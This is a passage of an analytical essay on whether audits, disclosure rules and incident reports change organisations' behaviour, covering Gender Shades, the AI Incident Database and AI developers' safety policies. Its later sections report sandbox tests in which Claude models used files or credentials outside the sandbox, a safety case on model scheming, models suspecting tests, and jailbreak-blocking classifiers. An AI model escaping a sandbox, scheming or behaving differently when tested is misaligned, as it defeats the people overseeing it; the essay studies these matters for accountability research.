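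But environmental groups, regulators and the factories' own managers can understand the data. Environmental groups use it to plan campaigns, and intermediaries have built websites where people can look up a factory by postcode. Fung and colleagues report that companies promised to cut pollution after bad publicity, embarrassing demonstrations and complaints from their own employees. They doubt that companies would have responded if residents had quietly moved away, since that would have cost the companies nothing.

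The inventory's effect on pollution is harder to estimate than the effect of a surgery report card, because the law applied to the whole country at once and there were no states without it for comparison. Public pressure might explain any fall in reported releases, but so might other environmental rules, new technology or factory closings.

A reported cut also may not be real. Companies supply the figures, and a factory can lower its total by changing how it estimates its releases. Even an accurate fall in pounds may not make anyone safer. If a factory replaces 10,000 pounds of a mildly toxic solvent with 1,000 pounds of a chemical that is twenty times as harmful per pound, its reported total falls by 90 percent, but the potential harm doubles.

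The role of intermediaries is better documented in the mortgage market. American banks must disclose their home loans by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers look at these figures when choosing a bank, but community groups and economists used them to gather evidence of racial discrimination. Advocacy groups then built public cases against particular banks and negotiated changes in their lending. Jean Heller made similar use of the Tuskegee papers in her newspaper story. Organised users may also help a disclosure scheme last. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve, and that those which grew stronger had strong groups representing the people who used the information.

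### Improving the score instead of the result

Pressure from users makes an organisation want a better score, but the organisation can get one without improving its service. A Los Angeles restaurant could score higher because an inspector was sympathetic, and a New York surgeon could score higher by turning away a very ill patient. AI vendors face a similar temptation to improve only on the task that an auditor tested.

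A disclosure scheme is therefore more likely to work if cheating on the measure is harder than fixing the problem. For surgeons, one way to make cheating harder is to publish results for everyone with a particular illness, including patients who never have the operation. Refusing to operate on a very sick patient then doesn't remove that person from the statistics.

In California and Wisconsin, which had report cards by illness in the early 1990s, Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of a shift towards operating on healthier patients, and hospital readmissions for heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The report cards used less detailed records than those in New York and Pennsylvania, and the federal government had already published similar figures for every state,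 so the report cards may have put less pressure on doctors.

Checks by outsiders can help too, but only if the outsiders are independent and can get the information they need. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection to draw lessons for AI. All of the systems gave auditors some way to get otherwise confidential information, such as the right to enter a building or inspect financial records. Outside auditors of AI products have often struggled to get comparable access. Raji and colleagues also warn that auditors may go easy on a company that selects and pays them, and that vague standards can turn a certificate into "cheap talk".

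## What followed published AI audits and incident reports

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three gender-classification products. They ran the tests in 2017 and did not need confidential access, because any software developer could use the products. The following year Buolamwini and another colleague repeated the test on newer versions of the products, so there are figures from before and after the audit.

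### Gender Shades and the second test

Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament, who according to the MIT Media Lab came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Lighter-skinned people made up 80 percent of one test set that researchers were already using and 86 percent of another, so a product could do well on both while failing many people with darker skin.

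The three products were still 88 to 94 percent accurate overall on the new photographs. *Gender Shades* broke the errors down by skin type and sex. Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the photographs but at least 61 percent of each product's mistakes.

On 19 December 2017, before publishing, the researchers sent the paper, with the company names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. Computer-security researchers do much the same when they find a software flaw, reporting it privately and allowing time for a fix before they publish. Irwin Schatz, by contrast, wrote to the Tuskegee researchers with no deadline and no plan to go to the press.

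IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested all three companies' products in August 2018, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The first audit had not covered Amazon or Kairos.

| Product | Named in the 2018 audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
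|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women. IBM's product misclassified roughly 94 of them in 2017 and 46 in 2018, while Microsoft's misclassified about 56 in 2017 and 4 in 2018. For lighter-skinned men, every error rate was below 1 percent in both years.

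### What the second test can establish

The three named products clearly got better at this test. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, so the companies could not have trained their products on them. But *Gender Shades* contained enough information to build a similar set, and IBM built one. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found.

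IBM had counted only the answers its product gave with at least 99 percent confidence. In the original audit, the product's confidence was close to 100 percent for lighter-skinned people but went as low as about 75 percent for darker-skinned women. IBM's rule therefore probably excluded many of the hardest photographs of darker-skinned women. A company that chooses how to score its own fix can make the fix look much more complete than it is.

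Whether the audit caused the improvements is harder to establish. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can tell how fast those products were improving. Kairos might have had an error rate of 45 percent in 2017 and halved it, as IBM did. The flaw in the restaurant-grade research could be found only because Orange County's salmonella figures included data from before the grades began.

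The companies also differed in other ways. Raji and Buolamwini chose Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police. Both companies could read about the audit in the newspapers, so neither was isolated from it. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that in October 2018, two months after the second test, Kairos released a new algorithm that its chief executive said the research had inspired. In the August test, IBM and Kairos differed by only about 15 faces, so another set of photographs might have reversed their order.

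The pattern of improvement is also only weak evidence that the companies were responding to the audit. Darker-skinned women gained most, but the products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have appeared mainly among the other groups.

The companies' own announcements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions, and a company has little reason to credit a critic who had no influence on it. The audit probably prompted those two fixes, or at least brought them forward. The evidence is weaker for Megvii, which said less publicly, although Raji and Buolamwini looked only at English-language blog posts and American media.

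It is also unclear whether the private warning or the publicity mattered more. IBM released its new version two weeks after the New York Times story, but had known about the problem for nearly two months. It may have started work before the story and hurried to finish afterward.

Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several competitors at once, because none of them would want to be the one that hadn't fixed its product. This is plausible, and it fits the idea that disclosure works best when it affects something a company cares about. But Amazon reacted differently when the second test named it in January 2019. Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud-computing business, replied that the researchers had used an old version and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising a face. He said Amazon's own test had produced no false matches at a 99 percent confidence threshold.

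Wood was right that the tasks differ, but that also means his face-matching test could not show that Amazon had fixed the gender errors. He also mentioned a significant update in November 2018, after the second test, which may have reduced those errors. In June 2019 Buolamwini told a committee of Congress that she had met "corporate hostility" for publishing her research, according to the *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019).

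### Effects beyond the audited task

More accurate gender classification is useful only if it makes someone better off, and most of the serious worries about these products concerned other tasks. In 2020, researchers tested commercial products on photographs of celebrities and found the gains concentrated on gender classification, the task the first audit had measured. Companies had improved the published error rate more than they had fixed the underlying problem, much as some New York surgeons improved their death rates by turning away very sick patients. The companies' behaviour was less harmful because their scores could improve without anyone's results getting worse.

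The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar problem across the industry in 2019. It tested 189 algorithms, in part on whether they could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. If police rely on a false match, they may arrest the wrong person, which is much worse than a wrong guess about gender.

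IBM tried to fix the bias by building a more diverse set of training photographs. It used images that people had posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, under licences allowing reuse, but the people pictured had not agreed to help train face-recognition software. More accurate software can also make surveillance more effective, so some critics wanted limits on its use even if the errors disappeared. When the second test came out, Buolamwini asked Amazon to stop providing its product to the police.

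The companies made larger concessions in June 2020, during mass protests for racial equality in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its product until Congress passed a law on the technology. *Gender Shades* had not produced such restrictions on use in the two years after it came out.

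The protests were the immediate cause, but the audit had given campaigners evidence to cite. Amazon shareholders used it in a letter arguing that the company should stop selling the technology to law enforcement, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and other cities had already begun to restrict or ban the technology.

### Which audits lead to changes

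*Gender Shades* is famous partly because companies responded to it, so it is weak evidence of what follows a typical audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, some of which discuss auditing without auditing a particular system. They also looked at work by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants.

A review of AI audits found that only some led to accountability, and it describes effects such as product recalls, redesigns and bans as fairly uncommon. *Can AI be Accountable?* gives a more positive account of the review. That account fits the cases from journalism and the courts much better than it fits the academic papers.

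| Who did the work | What they examined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Facebook's targeting of housing advertisements | A US government settlement made Facebook stop using one of its audience tools |
| Journalists | An algorithm for liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients | Abolition of the algorithm |
| American Civil Liberties Union | Algorithmic cuts to disability support in Idaho | A court order stopped the cuts |
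| Foxglove, a non-profit legal group | A UK Home Office algorithm for sorting visa applications | The Home Office stopped using it |
| Academics | 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures for training AI | Withdrawal of the collection |
| ORCAA, a consultancy | Hiring software from the company HireVue | HireVue dropped facial analysis, but only after a separate complaint to a regulator |

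It would be a mistake to credit the ORCAA audit for HireVue's change to its product. The change came after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Buolamwini had also warned in the New York Times in 2018 that employers using the software should check it for bias. HireVue commissioned the audit and decided what it would cover, and critics later accused the company of misrepresenting the results.

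Birhane and colleagues found that audits tended to have an impact when the auditors named a particular product or organisation, made specific demands of it, and worked to tell the public, regulators or the people affected about their findings. Audits also tended to have an impact when the auditors, or the people they worked with, had some power over the organisation, such as the legal authority to demand documents. These factors seemed to matter more than the technical details of the test or whether it took place before or after release.

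Many academic auditors measured a problem carefully without saying who should do what about it. The word "accountability" appears in only 14 percent of the abstracts of papers that audit a product, model or algorithm, while some form of "bias" appears in 32.5 percent. Publishing a paper was often the auditors' main goal.

Journalists had the most impressive results in the review, but the comparison with academics is unfair. Birhane and colleagues gathered every qualifying paper they could find from selected conferences, including unremarkable ones. For journalism, they examined ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets doing this kind of work. A review that compared these outlets' best investigations with a few famous academic audits might find a much smaller difference.

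The review probably also missed some effects of academic work. It left out general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, where some of the most influential audits may have appeared. An academic paper's influence can also take years to show, as with the withdrawals of 2020. But Birhane and colleagues counted impact generously, and even press coverage of a neglected harm could qualify. It is a bad sign that so many papers had no clear effect even by this standard.

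The review does not report how often each feature appeared among audits that failed. Perhaps most unsuccessful auditors also named a company and made specific demands. For now, the list is sensible advice to auditors but weaker evidence about what causes organisations to change.

### Responses in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incident reports, mostly news stories. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where official investigators study accidents and the whole industry can learn from their findings. The database has no investigators of its own and relies on people to submit published reports, almost all of them in English.

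In 2023 the database's editors began tagging reports that contain a public, official response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the whole database as of 10 March 2025 and read the material on every incident with a tagged response.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with at least one tagged response | 48 of 962 | 5.0% |
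| Reports tagged as responses | 163 of 4,743 | 3.4% |
| Tagged reports that met the database's own definition | 5 of 163 | 3.1% |
| All reports that met the definition | 5 of 4,743 | 0.1% |

(One passage in the paper gives the number of tagged reports as 64, but its statement that 97 percent of them failed the definition fits 163.)

Of the other 158 tagged reports, some recorded what victims, parents or politicians had said, and others quoted a company's answers to a journalist, which often blamed somebody else. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. After a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

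Even the official responses did little more than acknowledge the incidents. Richards and colleagues describe three of these incidents: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch in 2016; a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre; and Google's Gemini, which generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. In each case the organisation promised to improve but gave no details of what it had learned or would do differently.

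A tag records a developer's statement, and companies can act without making one, so these figures don't show that developers did nothing about 95 percent of incidents. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day of launching it and published a blog post later. The shutdown did far more than the post to stop the racist messages. If Microsoft had shut Tay down and said nothing, the harm would have ended just as quickly, but the editors would have had no official response to tag.

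Fixes are also less likely to reach the database than failures. News outlets cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but usually not the software update that fixes it three months later. One frequent contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for reports on an incident when they ran out of time or new articles stopped adding anything interesting. A contributor who stops at that point could easily miss a later fix.

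Another problem with the 3.4 percent figure is that it compares the tagged reports with all reports since 2019, although the editors started tagging only in 2023. They tagged some older incidents, including Tay, but probably did not review all of them. Richards and colleagues report that 5.8 percent of the incidents added since tagging began have a response.

In some cases no developer or deployer could have published an official response, such as when an anonymous caller uses a cloned voice to defraud a couple. Many other incidents are allegations, and a company that investigates and finds no fault may have nothing to correct. The true share of incidents that led to corrective action could therefore be much higher than 5 percent. It could also be lower, because most of the tagged responses were not corrective action.

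The figures are better evidence about whether developers will volunteer information. The editors hoped that companies would submit their own accounts, as they sometimes do with security flaws, but Richards and colleagues found no sign that any had. Even the few official responses lacked the technical detail that another developer would need to avoid the same mistake. Asking companies to report voluntarily does not seem to work, which is one argument for making incident reports a legal duty.

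### Who got a response

Incidents in the database are more likely to have a tagged response when neither the developer nor the organisation using the system is known than when the same organisation made and ran it. Incidents where neither is known make up about 9 percent of all incidents but 29 percent of those with a tagged response. Converting these percentages into counts gives roughly 14 tagged incidents out of 90, or 15 percent. When the same organisation made and ran the system, it was about 16 out of 430, or 4 percent.

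The main reason is public controversy. About 80 percent of the incidents with nobody identifiable behind them involve deepfakes, realistic fake images, videos or recordings. In 2023 students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. This incident alone has 21 tagged responses. Parents wrote to each other and organised meetings, the police investigated, and the school took steps to educate its students. One 14-year-old victim started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to lobby for a new law.

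These are signs of a strong public reaction, and the tags contain little information about the maker of the software. State politicians promised legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing such images. Richards and colleagues note that the debate focused on punishing the people who make the images and gave little attention to the social media companies whose anonymous accounts can hide them.

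Controversy may also change whom people blame. The database contains 41 incidents in which a Tesla crashed and its users were among those harmed. Reports of crashes involving self-driving features often blame the human driver. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to offer an unfinished system. It was the third reported case of a Tesla on Autopilot hitting a parked emergency vehicle. News coverage of the first two evidently had not prevented the third, although with so many cars on the road, a partial fix might not have prevented every crash.

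Organisations seem to get better treatment than individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay harmed users, but it opened an official investigation within a month when a later incident harmed another organisation. Organisations have lawyers and press offices, and may be business partners that a technology company wants to keep. But Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it relies heavily on one pair of cases that differ in many other ways. For example, Microsoft might have become more careful in the years between them.

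The law made a clearer difference. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a system made and run by one organisation harmed users. In three of these, authorities held the organisation to account, including under existing laws on trading and personal data. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, ranging from a statement to the temporary removal of a feature.

The group of incidents in which government bodies harmed members of the public with AI systems they had bought drew very few responses, even though some of the harms were as serious as wrongful arrest. One came from the Detroit police, who changed how they use face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Researchers had by then been publishing evidence of racial bias in such software for years, but the change seems to have needed a court case brought by someone the technology had harmed.

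### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The newer figures show many more incidents but little about what developers did afterwards. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite counts from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. It recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 (up 56 percent) and 362 in 2025 (up 55 percent).

Williams and Scurrell think the increase shows that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check that it is safe. That may be right, but the counts would have risen anyway as more people used AI and more journalists wrote about it. If the number of people using AI systems had tripled between 2023 and 2025, for example, incidents per user would have fallen by about a fifth, because the incident count grew by a factor of only 2.4. The count also does not show how many of the 362 incidents in 2025 repeated problems developers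 already knew about from earlier reports.

Repeat incidents would be a more useful measure than official responses because they show whether the harm continued. Counting them requires monitoring a system after the first incident, which often doesn't happen. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they used, and only 9 percent of small firms did. They also report that 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. Without monitoring, an organisation may not know whether its own fix worked.

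Williams and Scurrell also describe a case in which developers and governments moved quickly. In mid-2026, new AI models proved able to find large numbers of previously unknown software security flaws without human help. A rapid cycle of deployment, suspension and redeployment followed. Suspension is a much stronger response than most in the incident database. But they attribute these decisions to trade policy and to disclosures about what the models could do, and object that no independent evaluator was in a position to challenge them. The case therefore suggests that evidence of a dangerous capability can affect a release, but it does not show that outside auditors can have the same effect.

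More recent audits in the style of *Gender Shades* have tested newer products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tests two image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for gender and skin-tone bias in the people they depict. It cites the improvements that Raji and Buolamwini measured as evidence that public evaluations can lead to meaningful changes. To find out whether this audit has the same effect, researchers would need to run the same prompts on later versions of both products, preferably alongside a competitor also tested at the start.

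## Rules that tie an AI evaluation result to an action

A company that receives a critical audit can decide afterwards whether to respond. Some AI developers have tried to decide beforehand by making if-then commitments. Suppose the PHS had promised in 1932 to treat every man in the Tuskegee study if the syphilitic men began dying at twice the rate of the controls. Its 1946 paper reported that the proportion who had died was nearly twice as high among the syphilitic men, so any reader could have asked why treatment had not begun. But the PHS could have replied that the difference fell just short of the threshold, or rewritten the promise a week before the paper came out. AI developers have faced versions of both problems.

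### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment needs a threshold, a way to test for it, a safeguard, and someone who decides whether the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. The easiest to follow concerns chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage.

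Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, lists several kinds of evidence, and no single test decides the outcome. Experts tried to get dangerous help out of the model, trials measured how much it improved people's work on virology protocols and a catastrophic biology scenario, and automated tests covered narrower skills. Anthropic's staff then write a risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group that helps choose the board.

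The safeguards for this threshold are called ASL-3 protections, after Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels. The most important are classifiers, separate language models that monitor users' messages and the main model's output and block dangerous exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff sorted possible uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

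The classifiers mainly defend against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic reasons that building a weapon takes a long series of difficult steps, so an attacker would need help repeatedly, and one leaked fact matters much less. The company also pays outsiders who find such jailbreaks, exempts some vetted organisations from the classifiers, and tries to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without safeguards.

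The current policy is looser than this sequence suggests. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, so the safeguard for this threshold is already in place and less depends on a new test result.

### Safeguards added in 2025

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out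 that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3 protections, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. It added the safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

According to the same document, after releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the rule applied and to start learning from mistakes. The test results for Opus 4 therefore cannot have been the main cause of the safeguard. The results for Sonnet 3.7 probably mattered more, because they showed improvement on weapons-related tasks and suggested that later models would soon be near the threshold.

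The rule may have mattered most. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers. The company has an obvious interest in saying that its policy worked, but the claim is plausible because the company needed the classifiers ready by a particular launch and would otherwise have had less reason to hurry.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI published mixed results in the product's system card.

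| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that had gone wrong | Above the human average of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | Above 63%, a score that only the top fifth of PhD-level experts reached, but not above the experts' combined 80% |
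| 10 very hard biology questions that needed a literature search | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier model |

The last comparison is biased in the new product's favor because the testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that would not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10, but found errors that could delay a partly trained attacker by months.

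OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product met the definition of High. It applied the label anyway, reasoning that its earlier models had already been close and that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold. This approach is sensible because a company that checks only whether each model is much more dangerous than the last may never find a release that triggers its rule.

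Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had put in the High category for biological risk. The classification was a judgment call, but once OpenAI had made it, the framework committed the company to adding safeguards. OpenAI soon treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, again without definitive evidence. By August 2026, OpenAI was applying the High rules for cybersecurity, as well as those for biology and chemistry, to new models.

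### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took a stronger step on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers had similar tools.

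This was a restriction, one of the stronger forms of corrective action, and it followed directly from evaluations. But Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". None of the policy's four thresholds is about cyberattacks, so it could hardly have required the restriction. The company also chose, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before employees could use an early version widely.

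The restriction on this type of model lasted nine weeks. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic began offering Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. Its main safeguard, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), passes questions on cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic released the same underlying model to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed. The partner group, Project Glasswing, had expanded that month from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

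| Decision | What the tests showed | Did a company rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the weapons threshold | Perhaps, but Anthropic had already decided to add them |
| "High" safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains on a model family already near the threshold | Yes, but only after OpenAI chose the classification |
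| Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws | No |
| Safeguards on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The model was powerful in biology and cybersecurity | Yes for biology, no for cybersecurity |

The most drastic of these decisions was the only one that no rule required. This weakens the case that rules are necessary for action, though a company that acts voluntarily once may not do so again when a competitor is about to release something similar.

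All of this evidence comes from the companies, which don't report what they would have done anyway. A developer with no framework might still block questions about pathogens because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or an actual attack. A system card describes the test and then the safeguard, which makes the test seem to have led to the safeguard. Historians could compare the Tuskegee papers with the PHS's letters, but outsiders have no such archive for AI companies. Launch plans written before the tests would be much better evidence than a report written after the decision. As with audits, cases in which nothing changed are also less likely to become known.

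### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

In established risk management, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later judges its results against them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out these stages and finds that safety practices for advanced AI often don't fit them. Anthropic has revised its criteria several times as results came in. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's policy and the dated updates on the company's website.

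| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval led to rushed tests | The latest evaluations had been three days late |
| 31 March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next safety level's tests before building a model at the current level | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels | Anthropic activated ASL-3 less than two months later |
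| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were the likelier danger | Claude Opus 4 came out about a week later |
| 24 February 2026 | No more promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what competitors do | One company cannot make the industry safe alone | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that one threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
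| 2 April 2026 | A clearer definition of that threshold, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | The Mythos Preview system card came out five days later |
| 8 July 2026 | A further revision of the same threshold | The idea had "proven difficult to operationalize" | Mythos-class models had been on general sale for a month |

The February rewrite was the most important. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the old policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It says it remains free to pause at other times.

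Anthropic gives three main reasons. First, governments had moved slowly, so the company could not count on rules that would bind everyone. Second, some of the protections it expected to need might be impossible for one company to provide. As an example, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Third, the tests were much less conclusive than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available.

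The argument about competitors is reasonable, because the world may end up less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one carries on. But every developer can make the same argument, including the careless one. The argument is also strongest when competition is fierce, which is when a commitment to pause would be most useful.

The timing looks bad, too. According to the system card, Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. This does not show that the company changed the rule to suit the model. A rewrite of that size must have taken longer than a few days, and companies naturally discover what is wrong with a threshold when a model gets close to it. Anthropic also made some of its rules stricter. It now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and in April it gave the trust the power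 to demand an outside review. Its changes are also unusually easy to criticise because it dates them and publishes its reasons. A company whose revisions are harder to trace could have a worse record without anyone noticing.

Whether a model crosses the threshold for AI research can depend heavily on how the threshold is defined. Under the definition used since February, a model crosses it if AI compresses two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the progress in what models can do, which is much harder to reach. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years in one would be an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Researchers who work twice as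 fast would probably fall well short of that, partly because they would still have to wait for computers.

Five days after this clarification, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend. It attributed the jump to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

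Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if, for example, AI tools doubled the pace of progress while a shortage of chips halved it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and a steady overall pace may continue without accelerating. That aim is coherent, but the policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only once a model crosses this threshold, unless the trust asks for one earlier. A narrower definition can therefore delay the required outside check of the company's reasoning.

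Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards for the biological threshold because they could not rule out the danger. When Anthropic became less sure about the AI research threshold, it wrote additional reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but it did not act as though a model had crossed the threshold. The difference may reflect how much disruption an unnecessary safeguard would cause. A filter on questions about pathogens affects a small share of customers, whereas the measures for automated research would affect the whole company.

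### Results with no action attached

A developer can also publish a detailed evaluation without explaining what it decided as a result. Google DeepMind did this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

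*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outsiders spent about four person-months checking this argument. They also read DeepMind's safety framework and the document it published with Gemini 2.5, but could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review does not answer the question.

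Whether DeepMind relied on the safety case matters because the reviewers found a serious weakness in it. An AI model with permission to change important software might do widespread damage without hiding anything, much as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. If DeepMind relied on the safety case, its decision had a gap, and if it did not, the public does not know what it relied on instead. The reviewers still thought the safety case unusually clear compared with what most developers publish, so companies that explain less may have gaps that nobody can find.

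The rates of bad behaviour reported in system cards have the same limitation. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

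Anthropic may well have worked to achieve the large improvement from 39 percent, but its policy does not set a rate at which it must retrain a model or hold it back. The policy calls for "a strong argument" that misbehaving models will not commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and Anthropic's own executives judge whether the argument is strong enough. A reader who learns that the rate is 3.1 percent cannot tell whether 10 percent would have stopped the release. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so its rate in real use could be different.

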